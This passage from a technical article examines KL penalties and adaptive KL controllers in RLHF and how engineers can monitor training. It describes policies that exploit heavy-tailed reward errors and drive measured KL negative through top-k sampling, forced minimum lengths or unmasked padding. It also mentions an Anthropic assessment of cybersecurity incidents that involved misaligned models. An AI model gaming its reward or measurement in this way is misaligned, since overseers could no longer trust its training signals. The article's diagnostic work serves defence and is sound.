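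A more direct test is to compare different training methods at the same KL. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with nine methods and scored it with a separate, held-out reward model. One method, DRO, judges a policy by the worst reward it could plausibly be earning, given that the reward model may be wrong. Their own method, DRRO, judges it by how far it could plausibly fall short of the best alternative policy. A third method averages several reward models. These three reached their best held-out scores at nearly the same KL:

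| Method | KL (nats) | Gain in training reward | Gain in held-out reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO | 32.5 | 2.53 | 1.43 |
| Average of reward models | 33.3 | 2.55 | 0.94 |
| DRO | 33.3 | 2.55 | 0.79 |

An engineer who saw only the KL and training-reward curves would have thought the three policies were equivalent, but DRRO's held-out gain was 1.8 times DRO's. The figures are averages over five seeds. The held-out judge was a reward model, so the gap in human preference could be larger or smaller.

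### Rare outputs with extreme scores

If a reward model gives a few outputs enormous scores, a policy can earn a very high reward while its KL stays small. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward with a KL from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero.

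We can build such a policy from the reference model by raising the share of outputs that score above some threshold t to 10/t. Those outputs then contribute at least 10 points to the mean reward. The table gives the resulting KL for two distributions of the reference model's scores. One is heavy-tailed, with a share 1/t² of outputs scoring above t. The other is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point.

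| Threshold t | Share of the policy's outputs above t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, bell curve (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 5,000,000 |

A policy can raise its average reward by moving a little probability onto rare outputs with very high scores. If scores under the reference policy have a heavy tail, the KL needed for a given gain shrinks as those scores get more extreme. If they follow a normal distribution, the KL needed grows, and with a standard deviation of 1 point, raising the average by 10 points takes at least 50 nats by any method.

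When the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, the true reward hardly changes, provided it isn't heavy-tailed too. At a threshold of 1,000, 99% of the policy's outputs are like the reference model's, and the other 1% exploit an error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

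They also discuss the adaptive controller from 2019, which holds KL at a finite target. That target puts a ceiling on the true reward, which they think would probably end up close to the reference model's level. Their argument is about a toy model and is not a theorem. In it, a policy can keep earning more reward by making its exploits more extreme, but to stay at the same KL it has to exploit less often or let its ordinary answers get worse. Once the reward from exploits is large, worse ordinary answers lose the policy less reward than exploiting less often would.

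Adjusting β doesn't solve the problem in principle. The penalised objective's highest possible value is β log Z(x), and a heavy tail in the reward makes Z(x) infinite for every β, so no penalty strength gives the objective a best policy. Real outputs have a maximum length, so their scores are finite, but the same problem arises if a few scores are large enough.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to have this problem. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that would get misleadingly high scores. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and newer sources of reward may behave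 differently, but capping the reward rules the problem out.

### The case for chi-squared divergence

Rare, extreme outputs are cheap in KL because KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising the chi-squared divergence instead, which averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π, ρ) = the average of π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) − 1 over the outputs y that the policy writes.

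If an output becomes ten times less probable under the reference model, its log-ratio grows by 2.3 nats but its ratio grows tenfold. In the heavy-tailed table, KL falls from 0.60 to almost zero while χ² stays at about 100 in every row, so a χ² penalty would catch this exploit at any threshold. It would not catch every such exploit, because with an even heavier tail, such as 1/t^1.5, χ² also shrinks towards zero.

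Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for rewards that have a positive correlation c with the true reward on the reference model's outputs:

true gain ≥ (1/c) · (training gain − √((1 − c²) · χ²)),

with each gain in standard deviations. The guarantee is strong for small changes and soon becomes empty for large ones. In the normal model, the policies that a KL penalty produces have χ² = exp(2·KL) − 1. With c = 0.6, the formula guarantees an improvement only up to a KL of about 0.4 nats. At 10 nats, it allows the true reward to fall by 29,000 standard deviations, though in that model it actually rises by 2.68.

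A policy with a low KL can have almost any χ², but a high KL always comes with a high χ² because 1 + χ² is at least exp(KL). *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the reward model's average error on the policy's outputs by its typical error on the training data, multiplied by √(1 + χ²). At a KL of 10 nats, that factor is at least 148. Even a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 then gives a bound of at least 14.8, which guarantees nothing because no error on that scale can exceed 1.

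The experimental evidence for preferring χ² to KL in language models is modest. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. With the best setting for each penalty, the median true reward was 16.94 for χ² and 16.81 for KL. That gap of 0.13 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27 across five seeds, though the χ² runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The starting model scored 16.37 and training without a penalty lowered the median to 9.16, so having a penalty mattered far more than which one was used.

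χ² also doesn't distinguish the direction of a change. In the normal model it depends only on KL, so the cheerful and gloomy policies, which have the same KL, also have the same χ². The theorem doesn't cover sign errors because it requires a positive correlation.

Laidlaw and colleagues also identify a problem for systems that act over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy learned to give slightly less insulin because its reward counted the cost of the drug. Each dose was close to what the original policy would have chosen, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the differences between individual doses did not capture this drift. The distinction between individual actions and their cumulative effect disappears for a single chatbot reply, but the researchers expect it to matter for agents that hold long conversations or use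 tools.

### Forgetting follows KL more closely

KL predicts some harms better than others, and forgetting is the best-documented harm that it predicts well. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on a new task and measured how much of their earlier ability the models lost. The KL between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task alone, predicted this forgetting well.

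Their most precise result comes from a small network that had learned to classify images of digits and clothing. They trained it further on the digits, then tested how well it still recognised the clothes. KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whether they used reinforcement learning or trained on labelled examples. Changes in the network's weights accounted for at most 58%. This KL is averaged over the original model's outputs. The version used in RLHF, which is averaged over the policy's outputs, accounted for 93%.

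Lambert quotes the 0.96 figure in a lecture on language models, but Shenfeld and colleagues report 0.71 for those models. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The model forgot much less with reinforcement learning than with training on examples, even though the reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. They attribute this to the policy learning from its own outputs, so that it tends to find a solution close to where it started.

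An adaptive controller that holds KL steady therefore probably limits forgetting too, even when the reward is flawed, because moving far in almost any direction can damage old skills. But whether the policy is pursuing the right goal depends on the direction it moves, not the distance. A policy trained on a corrupted reward could keep nearly all its old skills and use them for the wrong purpose. Shenfeld and colleagues used rewards for correct answers throughout, so their result doesn't show that KL can reveal a bad reward.

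### Resetting the reference model

KL can also stay low because the reference model has changed. If engineers replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy, KL drops to zero because the two models are identical, but the policy keeps everything it learned before the reset. A reference model that trails behind the policy has a milder effect, because KL then measures only recent changes.

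*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a recipe of this kind, used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight successive runs. From time to time, the researchers replaced the reference model with a recent snapshot of the policy and restarted the optimiser, because the KL penalty was coming to dominate training and slowing improvement. They also did this when KL spiked, or when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Near the end of the first run, for example, training became unstable and validation scores dropped. The scores rose again after the researchers reset the reference model and continued with the same settings.

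The finished model outperformed the original by an average of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The resets helped train the model toward a goal that programs could check, and the researchers could use validation scores to measure progress independently of KL. But after a reset that follows a KL spike, later KL readings no longer reflect the change that caused the spike, whether or not anyone has identified it.

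Movement adds up quickly across resets. Huang and colleagues show that if each stage reaches its optimum with the same reward and β, the policy after n stages is

πₙ(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( n · r(x,y)/β ),

where ρ is the original reference model. This is the policy that a single stage would produce with β divided by n. In the normal model, its KL from the original is n² times the KL of one stage. With 10 nats per stage, the true distance is 40 nats after two stages and 90 after three, yet the KL curve never goes above 10. A reward three times too strong, with β fixed, produced the same 90 nats in a single run, and there the KL curve showed it.

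Huang and colleagues see this accumulation as the purpose of resetting. A strong penalty keeps each stage small and easy to optimise, and the resets still let the policy reach the best responses without coverage collapse. They say that DeepSeek's methods use resets and that methods behind the Kimi models do so implicitly. Their guarantees concern the reward used in training, so if that reward is wrong, resets help the policy reach the wrong optimum.

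An adaptive controller would make a reset even more permissive. The reset would remove all the penalty the policy had built up, and with KL back at zero, the controller would then start lowering β again, as it does at the beginning of a run.

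## When the KL measurement itself is wrong

The adaptive controller uses only an estimate of the KL, which the training code computes from a batch of outputs, and it holds that estimate at the target. If the estimate is 4 nats too low and the target is 10, the true KL settles at 14 while the measured KL stays at 10.

In a fixed-β run, a logging error like this makes the KL curve wrong but doesn't affect training, as long as the penalty is correct. An adaptive controller uses the measured KL to set β, so the error also changes the policy. Suppose a bug halves measured KL in the model with normally distributed rewards. The controller then lowers β from 0.224 to 0.158, and the true KL settles at 20 nats while the curve shows 10.

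### Three ways to estimate KL

The exact KL is a sum over every possible output, which is far too many to compute, so the code averages over a sample. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three formulas for the quantity to average. With u = ρ(y|x)/π(y|x), they are

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u.

The first is the ordinary log-ratio. The third adds u − 1, whose average over the policy's outputs is always zero, so k3 has the same average as k1. Suppose the reference model writes outputs A and B equally often, and the policy writes A 80% of the time:

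| Output | π | ρ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| Average over the policy's outputs | | | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.193 |

The true KL is 0.193 nats. On average, k1 and k3 match it and k2 is about 11% too low. But one sample in five is B, which the policy now writes less often than the reference model, and k1 for that sample is −0.916. With ten samples, the average of k1 has a 12% chance of being negative, although the true KL never is.

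A negative reading from a large batch late in a run points to a fault, because sampling noise is too small to explain it. In the normal model, k1 has a standard deviation of √(2·KL), or 4.47 nats at a KL of 10. Averaged over the 1,024 outputs of a style-task batch, the standard error is 0.14 nats, so a reading of zero would be more than 70 standard errors below the true KL. Slightly negative readings are expected in the first few updates, when the true KL is close to zero.

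Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, while that of k3 was only 1.4 times. At 0.5, the ratios were 2 and 1.7, and k2 was 25% too high. Schulman concluded that k3 appears to be strictly better. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) disputes this for distributions that are far apart, and the same algebra for normal distributions supports the objection. At 10 nats, k3 has a standard deviation of about 22,000 nats because u is enormous for a few very rare outputs. Most batches contain none of those outputs, so k3 usually gives about 9 nats instead of 10.

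Training code usually applies k3 to single tokens, where KL is much smaller, but caps can still distort the estimate. verl caps k3 at 10 per token. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.01, k3 is 45, and the cap reduces it to 10. If only one other token is possible, the true KL at that position is 0.64 nats, but the capped estimate averages 0.29.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, propose a less noisy estimator. At each position, it uses the two models' full next-token probabilities, not just those of the token the policy sampled, so no position can contribute a negative amount to the estimate.

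### How the reading goes below zero

All three formulas assume that the outputs are fair samples from the policy, but common generation settings break this assumption. Hugging Face warns TRL users that the policy can then learn to drive measured KL below zero. Because the penalty subtracts β times measured KL, a negative value adds to the reward, and increasing the reward this way can be much easier than getting better at the task.

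Top-k sampling can make the measured KL negative. It restricts each choice to the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose k is 50 and the top 50 tokens have a total probability of 0.9 under the reference model. The policy lowers this total to 0.3, keeps the tokens' relative probabilities the same, and spreads the other 0.7 thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. The sampler still picks the same 50 tokens with the same frequencies, so the text doesn't change. But each sampled token now has a log-ratio of log(0.3/0.9), or −1.10. Over 24 tokens, these add up to −26 nats, which increases the reward by almost 4 points at β = 0.15. The policy's true KL is at least +1.03 nats at each position.

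A forced minimum length has a similar effect, because the sampler ignores the end-of-text token until the output is long enough. The FAQ's explanation of this case appears to have the probabilities the wrong way round. A question on Hugging Face's forum, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, quotes a version that makes sense, in which the policy gives the end-of-text token a very high probability and all other tokens very low ones. Suppose the policy gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.99 at every position, and the reference model gives it 0.02. Without the forced minimum, this policy would usually write nothing. Each forced token has a log-ratio of log(0.01/0.98), or −4.6, and 20 of them add up to −92 nats.

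The quoted version also includes a fault that is missing from the FAQ. When outputs in a batch differ in length, the code adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If it doesn't mask these tokens in the KL calculation, the policy can lower the measured KL by assigning them low probability. Thirty padding tokens, each a thousand times less likely under the policy than under the reference model, contribute −207 nats. People reading the outputs would not notice this, because padding is not part of the text.

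Hugging Face recommends plain sampling with no top-k limit and no minimum length. OpenAI's 2019 code already sampled from the whole vocabulary. It also calculated log-probabilities at the same temperature it used for sampling, a setting that makes a model's choices more or less predictable. When Hugging Face left out this temperature adjustment in an informal test, KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

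Using k3 removes the negative readings but doesn't correct the estimate. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* explains that when the tokens aren't sampled from the policy, k3 remains non-negative but no longer estimates KL in either direction. It gives a plausible +0.90 nats per token in the top-k example. In the minimum-length example, it gives +92 nats for each forced token, so the controller would raise β instead of lowering it.

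In *Unstable PPO training*, another forum post, a user fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reports a TRL warning with a KL of −5,529.82. Nobody in the thread identified the cause, so the example only illustrates how extreme a reading can get. The same run had an average probability ratio of about 2.4 quadrillion, against TRL's limit of 10, so it may have had other numerical problems. A lower learning rate only delayed the failure.

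### What the controller does with a negative reading

For the controller, −5,529.82 and −0.01 are the same. Any negative reading gives a relative error below −1, which the clip turns into −0.2, and β falls by 2%. After 100 such updates, β is at 13% of its starting value. The table follows a run that starts at β = 0.15 and has a measured KL of −26 nats, as in the top-k example:

| Updates | β | Reward gained from the negative KL |
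|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 3.9 |
| 35 | 0.074 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| 350 | 0.00013 | 0.003 |

The lower β helps somewhat because it shrinks the reward for exploiting the measurement. With β fixed at 0.15, that reward would stay at 3.9 points for the rest of the run. But the controller shrinks the real penalty at the same rate, and after a few hundred updates the penalty barely limits how far the policy can drift to raise its reward model score.

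The KL curve may eventually look normal again, because measured KL rises as training for reward moves the policy further. If the sampling fault keeps subtracting 26 nats, measured KL reaches a target of 6 nats only once the rest of the policy's movement amounts to 32 nats. The controller then starts raising β to hold KL there. This calculation assumes a constant error, but a real error would change as the policy did.

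### Averages per token

Some code logs the KL of a whole output, which is the sum over its tokens, and some logs the average per token. The choice matters when outputs change length:

| Output length in tokens | Whole-output KL at 0.05 nats per token | KL per token at 10 nats per output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 800 | 40 | 0.0125 |

If the controller holds the average KL at 0.05 nats per token while outputs grow from 200 to 800 tokens, the KL over the whole output quadruples but the plotted average stays flat. Filler lowers the average. Suppose a policy has 10 nats of KL in a 200-token answer and learns to add 600 tokens of boilerplate that the reference model would have been just as likely to write. The average falls to 0.0125 nats per token, although the original 200 tokens are as far from the reference model as before. The controller then lowers β because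 the average is well below target.

Summing KL over the whole output has the opposite drawback. If a reasoning model needs longer outputs to solve harder problems, a fixed target for the sum leaves less KL for each token, and the controller tightens the penalty unnecessarily.

The 2019 targets of 6 and 10 nats were for whole continuations. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* and the sample code in Lambert's lecture likewise describe a penalty that sums over tokens. The controllers in verl, PyTorch and RL4LMs each compare a single KL value with the target, so the unit depends on the code that calls them. verl separately logs a per-token average that compares the policy with an earlier copy of itself, but the controller doesn't use it.

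Using the wrong unit can remove the KL penalty even when sampling is correct. Suppose the target is 6 for the whole output, but the code supplies an average per token. A 24-token output with a KL on target then gives a reading of about 0.25. The controller's error stays at its lower limit, so β shrinks by 2% at every update, just as it does with a negative reading. If the target is instead 0.1 per token and the code supplies the sum over the whole output, β keeps rising until the policy can hardly change.

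### When the penalty has the wrong gradient

The KL reading can be accurate and the penalty still useless. To reduce KL, training needs its gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's weights. KL depends on those weights in two ways: they determine the log-ratio of each output and also how often the policy writes it. The gradient therefore has two parts:

∇KL = average of ∇k + average of k · ∇log π(y|x),

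where k is k1 or k3, and ∇ means the rate of change with respect to the weights.

Code that subtracts the penalty from the reward, as OpenAI's did in 2019, uses only the second part. Many newer programs add k to the loss and differentiate it, which gives only the first part. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that became popular with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, does this with k3. For the two-output example, the table shows the gradient with respect to the log-odds of A, which measures how strongly each version pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

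| Estimator | Where the code puts it | Pull towards the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | reward | 0.22 (correct) |
| k1 | loss | 0 |
| k2 | loss | 0.22 (correct) |
| k3 | loss | 0.30 |
| k3 | reward | −0.08 |

k1 in the loss has no effect on average because its gradient doesn't involve the reference model at all. k2 is a biased estimate of KL but has the right gradient. k3 in the reward pushes this policy further away.

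Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, proved that putting k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(ρ, π). This gradient also pulls the policy towards the reference model, but combined with a reward it leads to a different optimum. In the earlier toy case with a reward gap of one point and β = 0.1, the intended optimum favours the better output by 22,000 to 1. Their formula for the reversed penalty gives a ratio of only 20 to 1.

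They first tested this on a problem with 100 possible outputs, where they could calculate the exact gradient. When they tried to minimise KL with k1 in the loss, KL went up, probably because the updates were random noise. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave almost the same trade-off between reward and KL, which they attribute to the policy staying close to the reference model. The two methods differed clearly when the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large KL. The correct gradient reduced KL steadily, while k3 made little progress.

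Tang and Munos found a second error. Code that treats each token's KL separately ignores the effect of a token on the tokens after it, so it computes at best part of the gradient. Including the missing part reduced KL faster in the imitation test.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,300 math prompts with β = 0.5. With k1 in the loss, the training curves were almost the same as with no penalty. Both k2 and k3 limited the policy's drift from the reference model, k2 more than k3. The k3 penalty is weak where the policy has become much more confident than the reference model. For a token that is 100 times as likely under the policy, the factor that multiplies ∇log π is 4.6 with k2 and 0.99 with k3. For a token that is 100 times less likely, the factors are −4.6 and −99, so an occasional sample can cause a very large update with k3.

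Shah and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the versions on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with β from 0.05 to 1. k1 in the loss made training unstable at β = 1 for Qwen and at every setting except 0.1 for Llama. k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every setting. k3 in the loss was stable but less effective than k1 in the reward, which is the correct version. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward improved Qwen's accuracy by a relative 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training task. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. The experiments all used fixed penalties.

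An adaptive controller could make the worst of these errors more damaging. With k1 in the loss, a larger β cannot bring KL down. If KL is well above the target, the controller still raises β by 2% per update, and after 350 updates the noise from the penalty is a thousand times stronger. With k3 in the reward, a larger β can push KL up, so β can keep growing, as it does with a reversed KL sign. k3 in the loss is less dangerous because a larger β restrains the policy. The controller can then reach its target, though with a different mix of outputs than the engineers intended.

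verl's developers acknowledge the problem in a comment in their code. They offer an option called "k3+", which logs the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2.

### The Adam difference

Sometimes the KL reading is correct and the optimiser is at fault. In one of Hugging Face's GPT-2 XL runs, KL spiked to 17.5 nats early on because the policy really had moved. The cause was a small difference between two versions of Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes.

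Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients plus a small constant, ε, which damps updates to weights with tiny gradients. TensorFlow's version uses ε as given. PyTorch's in effect multiplies ε by √(1 − β₂ᵗ), where t is the number of updates so far and β₂ is an Adam setting unrelated to the KL coefficient. With the usual β₂ of 0.999, PyTorch's ε is about 32 times smaller at the first update, so early weight changes can be much larger than in TensorFlow. The difference disappears as t grows.

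To isolate the effect, Hugging Face recorded the prompts, outputs and rewards from OpenAI's original code and trained on them with each optimiser:

| After two epochs | TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL between policy versions | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Largest probability ratio for a token | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Share of ratios that PPO clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

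The KL was about six times larger with PyTorch's version of the optimiser than with TensorFlow's, and copying TensorFlow's formula removed the difference. In full runs, the smaller GPT-2 performed about the same with either version, so the choice mattered mainly for GPT-2 XL.

Hugging Face suggests that these early jumps may also contribute to negative KL. A sudden rise in KL makes the penalty large compared with the reward, so training may focus on lowering measured KL instead of improving the outputs. The controller would then raise β, making the penalty even larger.

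## What to monitor when KL is held at a target

An engineer who uses the adaptive controller needs other measurements for what the KL curve no longer shows. Some of them also reveal faults that the KL curve would not show even with β fixed. Unless another source is named, the numbers below are calculated from the model with normally distributed rewards, a target of 10 nats and a healthy β of 0.224, not measured in training runs.

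### Record β beside KL

The easiest check is to plot log β beside KL and set an alarm on each. β normally climbs during a healthy run, so its alarm should compare β with its value at the same point in an earlier healthy run.

The alarm also has to allow for differences between seeds, which show up in β instead of KL when the controller holds KL at its target. If fixed-β runs end between 8 and 12.5 nats, β in the matching adaptive runs will differ by up to 25%. An alarm set 50% above the healthy curve would not be triggered by those differences but would still catch a tripled reward. Since β can rise by only 2% per update, the alarm would take at least 21 updates to go off, about 1% of a style-task run.

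A second alarm should go off if β moves at its maximum rate for a hundred updates in a row. A long fall suggests that the target is out of reach or that the KL reading is wrong (negative, for example). A long rise suggests that the penalty isn't lowering KL.

If the code normalises the reward, it should also log the normalisation gain, because the strong flattery bonus then shows up in the gain and not in β. Neither number can be used to detect a symmetric sign error or a reward of normal strength that partly measures something other than what was intended.

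### Let KL move again

Freezing β for a while lets KL respond to later changes in training. Suppose the reward's pull on the policy is growing by 0.2% per update. The controller would hold KL at about 10.2 nats, but with β frozen, KL would reach 12.5 nats after 50 updates if the policy keeps up with the reward. The sampling error for a batch of 1,024 outputs is about 0.14 nats, so the rise would be easy to see. KL also tends to rise in a healthy run, so the engineer needs to freeze β in a healthy run for comparison.

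Freezing β does not expose a fault that the controller has already compensated for. If a bug tripled the reward earlier in the run, the controller has since raised β from 0.224 to 0.671, and freezing it there keeps KL at 10 nats. To expose the bug, the engineer has to reset β to 0.224, which sends KL towards 90 nats. It's safer to do this on a copy of the policy and stop at, say, 20 nats. A hundred updates on a copy would add about 5% to the compute used by a style-task run.

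This test can also distinguish an overly strong reward from a broken penalty, since both can make β rise. If KL rises when β is lowered, the penalty was working and the reward is too strong. If KL stays the same or falls, the penalty's gradient or sign is probably wrong.

Another option is to train a small model with a fixed β alongside the main one, using the same reward model. Ziegler and colleagues ran their controlled experiments on a 124-million-parameter model, less than a sixth the size of the one in their main tasks. But you need a healthy run of the small model to compare against, because the workable amount of KL varies with model size.

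If scores are normally distributed and the controller has reached a coefficient of β, fixing the coefficient at its healthy value of 0.224 would give a KL of 10 · (β/0.224)² nats. Tracking KL at a fixed coefficient therefore reveals the same changes in reward strength as tracking β under the controller, and misses the same sign errors.

### Compare saved checkpoints

The KL between saved checkpoints can reveal that the policy has changed direction. To measure it, the engineer saves the policy at intervals, samples a batch of outputs from the latest version, and averages the log-ratio of the probabilities that the latest version and an earlier one assign to those outputs. If the reward's sign flips halfway through a settled run, KL from the reference model eventually returns to its target of 10 nats, but KL from a checkpoint saved before the flip rises to 40.

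Three KL values are enough to estimate the angle between two checkpoints, A and B, as seen from the reference model:

c = (K_A + K_B − K_AB) / (2√(K_A · K_B)).

K_A and K_B are the two checkpoints' KLs from the reference model, and K_AB is the KL between them. A c of 1 means the checkpoints moved in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they moved in opposite directions. If both are 10 nats from the reference model and 12 nats from each other, c is 0.4. In the normal model, c is exactly the correlation between the two rewards that produced the checkpoints. In a real run, it would be a rough guide.

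If the sign is wrong from the start, all the checkpoints lie in the same wrong direction, so they look consistent with one another. The engineer can still catch the error by comparing them with the final policy from a trusted earlier run with the same task and reference model. In that comparison, c would be close to −1.

If the engineers retrain the reward model during the run, checkpoints will move apart whether the new version is better or worse, so a change in direction isn't necessarily a fault. This check mainly requires storage. A checkpoint takes about 3 gigabytes for the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 at four bytes per parameter, and 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes.

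### Recover the reward the policy is following

The formula for the optimal policy also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Here r is the reward that training used, including any bugs. The last term is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels when an engineer compares two of them. The test checks whether, in pairs of outputs where one is clearly better, the better one has the higher log-ratio.

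Suppose the task is cheerful writing, and the true scores of two continuations of the same passage are +1 and −1. The table shows their log-ratios in a healthy run and in one with the sign flipped from the start:

| | Healthy run | Sign flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the cheerful continuation | −5.5 | −14.5 |
| Log-ratio of the gloomy continuation | −14.5 | −5.5 |
| Cheerful minus gloomy | +8.9 | −8.9 |
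| Difference times β | +2 | −2 |

Both runs have a KL of 10 nats and a β of 0.224, so neither curve would reveal the error. The test recovers the true gap of 2 points in the healthy run and a gap of −2 points in the other.

All four log-ratios are negative because a policy at 10 nats mostly writes outputs that score around 4.47 on the training reward. Even in the healthy run, it has become less likely to write either of these continuations, so an engineer who checked only whether the cheerful text had become more likely would raise a false alarm.

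Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the same formula. Çağatan and Akgün call its reward implicit because DPO defines it through the policy's own probabilities. DPO adjusts the policy until the preferred output in each pair has the higher implicit reward. The monitoring test calculates the difference in implicit reward between two outputs for a PPO-trained policy, but doesn't use it for training. In DPO's terms, a difference of +2 corresponds to an 88% probability of preferring the cheerful continuation, and a difference of −2 to 12%.

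With many pairs, the test can also find a reward that is only partly wrong. If the pairs are random outputs from the reference model and the labels are perfect, the share in the right order depends only on the correlation between the training reward and the true reward:

| Training reward | Correlation with the true reward | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | 1 | 100% |
| 0.6 × intended + 0.8 × unrelated | 0.6 | 70% |
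| Intended + 3 × unrelated | 0.32 | 60% |
| Sign flipped | −1 | 0% |

With 200 pairs, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points, so the test can detect the flattery bonus even after normalisation has removed it from β.

Real labels are much less reliable than this assumes. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on only about 60% of comparisons between four outputs. For sentiment, they agreed with their hired labelers on 38%, where guessing would give 25%. Pairs that nobody would dispute are therefore a better test for a sign error. Engineers can also write pairs to test for a particular fault. For example, two answers that are equally good except that one flatters the user should have equal log-ratios in a healthy run. With the flattery bonus, a difference of one standard deviation in flattery produces a gap of 4.2 nats.

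Scoring the same pairs with the reward model helps locate a fault. If the policy has moved towards the gloomy text but the reward model gives the cheerful text the higher score, the mistake is probably in the code between them, as in OpenAI's 2019 bug. If the reward model also gives the gloomy text the higher score, the reward model or its training data is the more likely cause.

#### When training is incomplete

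The formula is exact only for the optimal policy, which few training runs reach. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between aiming at the wrong distribution and failing to get close to the right one, and either could cause a poor result on this test. At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero. If the policy has moved a tenth of the way to the optimum in log-probability, the gap in the example is 0.2 instead of 2. A gap that small has the right sign, but noise could easily hide it. The signs of the gaps over many pairs are therefore more informative than the size of any one gap.

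The test has a different weakness late in a run. At 10 nats, only about one in 3,900 of the policy's outputs has a training score below +1. PPO trains on the policy's own outputs, which by then provide almost no direct training signal for texts like the two in the example. The probabilities of those texts may change mainly as a side effect of other updates. Engineers should start the test early, when the policy still writes both kinds of text, and later add pairs from its recent outputs.

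The two texts in each pair should also have similar lengths, because a difference of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over an extra hundred tokens, which could reverse their order. The test takes little compute. Two hundred pairs contain 400 texts, fewer than half the outputs in one style-task batch, and the models only have to calculate probabilities for them.

### Score fixed prompts with an independent evaluator

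An evaluator that plays no part in training can judge the outputs directly. Çağatan and Akgün used GPT-4o-mini to compare their policies' summaries with fixed reference summaries. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so changes in the win rate come from the policy and not from random sampling. But an exploit that appears in 1% of sampled outputs may never appear in greedy ones, so an engineer who wants to catch it has to score some random samples too.

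The choice of opponent makes a large difference. In the normal model, these would be the policy's win rates if the evaluator always picked the output with the higher true reward:

| Training reward | Against the reference model | Against a healthy policy at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.6 × intended + 0.8 × unrelated | 97% | 10% |
| Intended + 3 × unrelated | 84% | 2% |
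| Sign flipped | 0.1% | almost 0% |

Training on almost any partly correct reward produces a policy that beats the reference model, so an 84% win rate against that model could be misleading. A saved policy from a healthy run is a much harder baseline to beat.

The evaluator must also be independent of the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the same group of labelers who trained it. A good result shows that the policy satisfies those labelers, but not that their judgements capture what the researchers care about. An evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the reward model would have the same problem.

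Fixed prompts also cover only the situations someone thought to include. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, after its pre-release auditing had given no warning of such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with a configuration error that leaves no permitted solution. Such a test can catch a repeat of a known failure, but detecting a new one may require a different prompt.

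### Have people read samples

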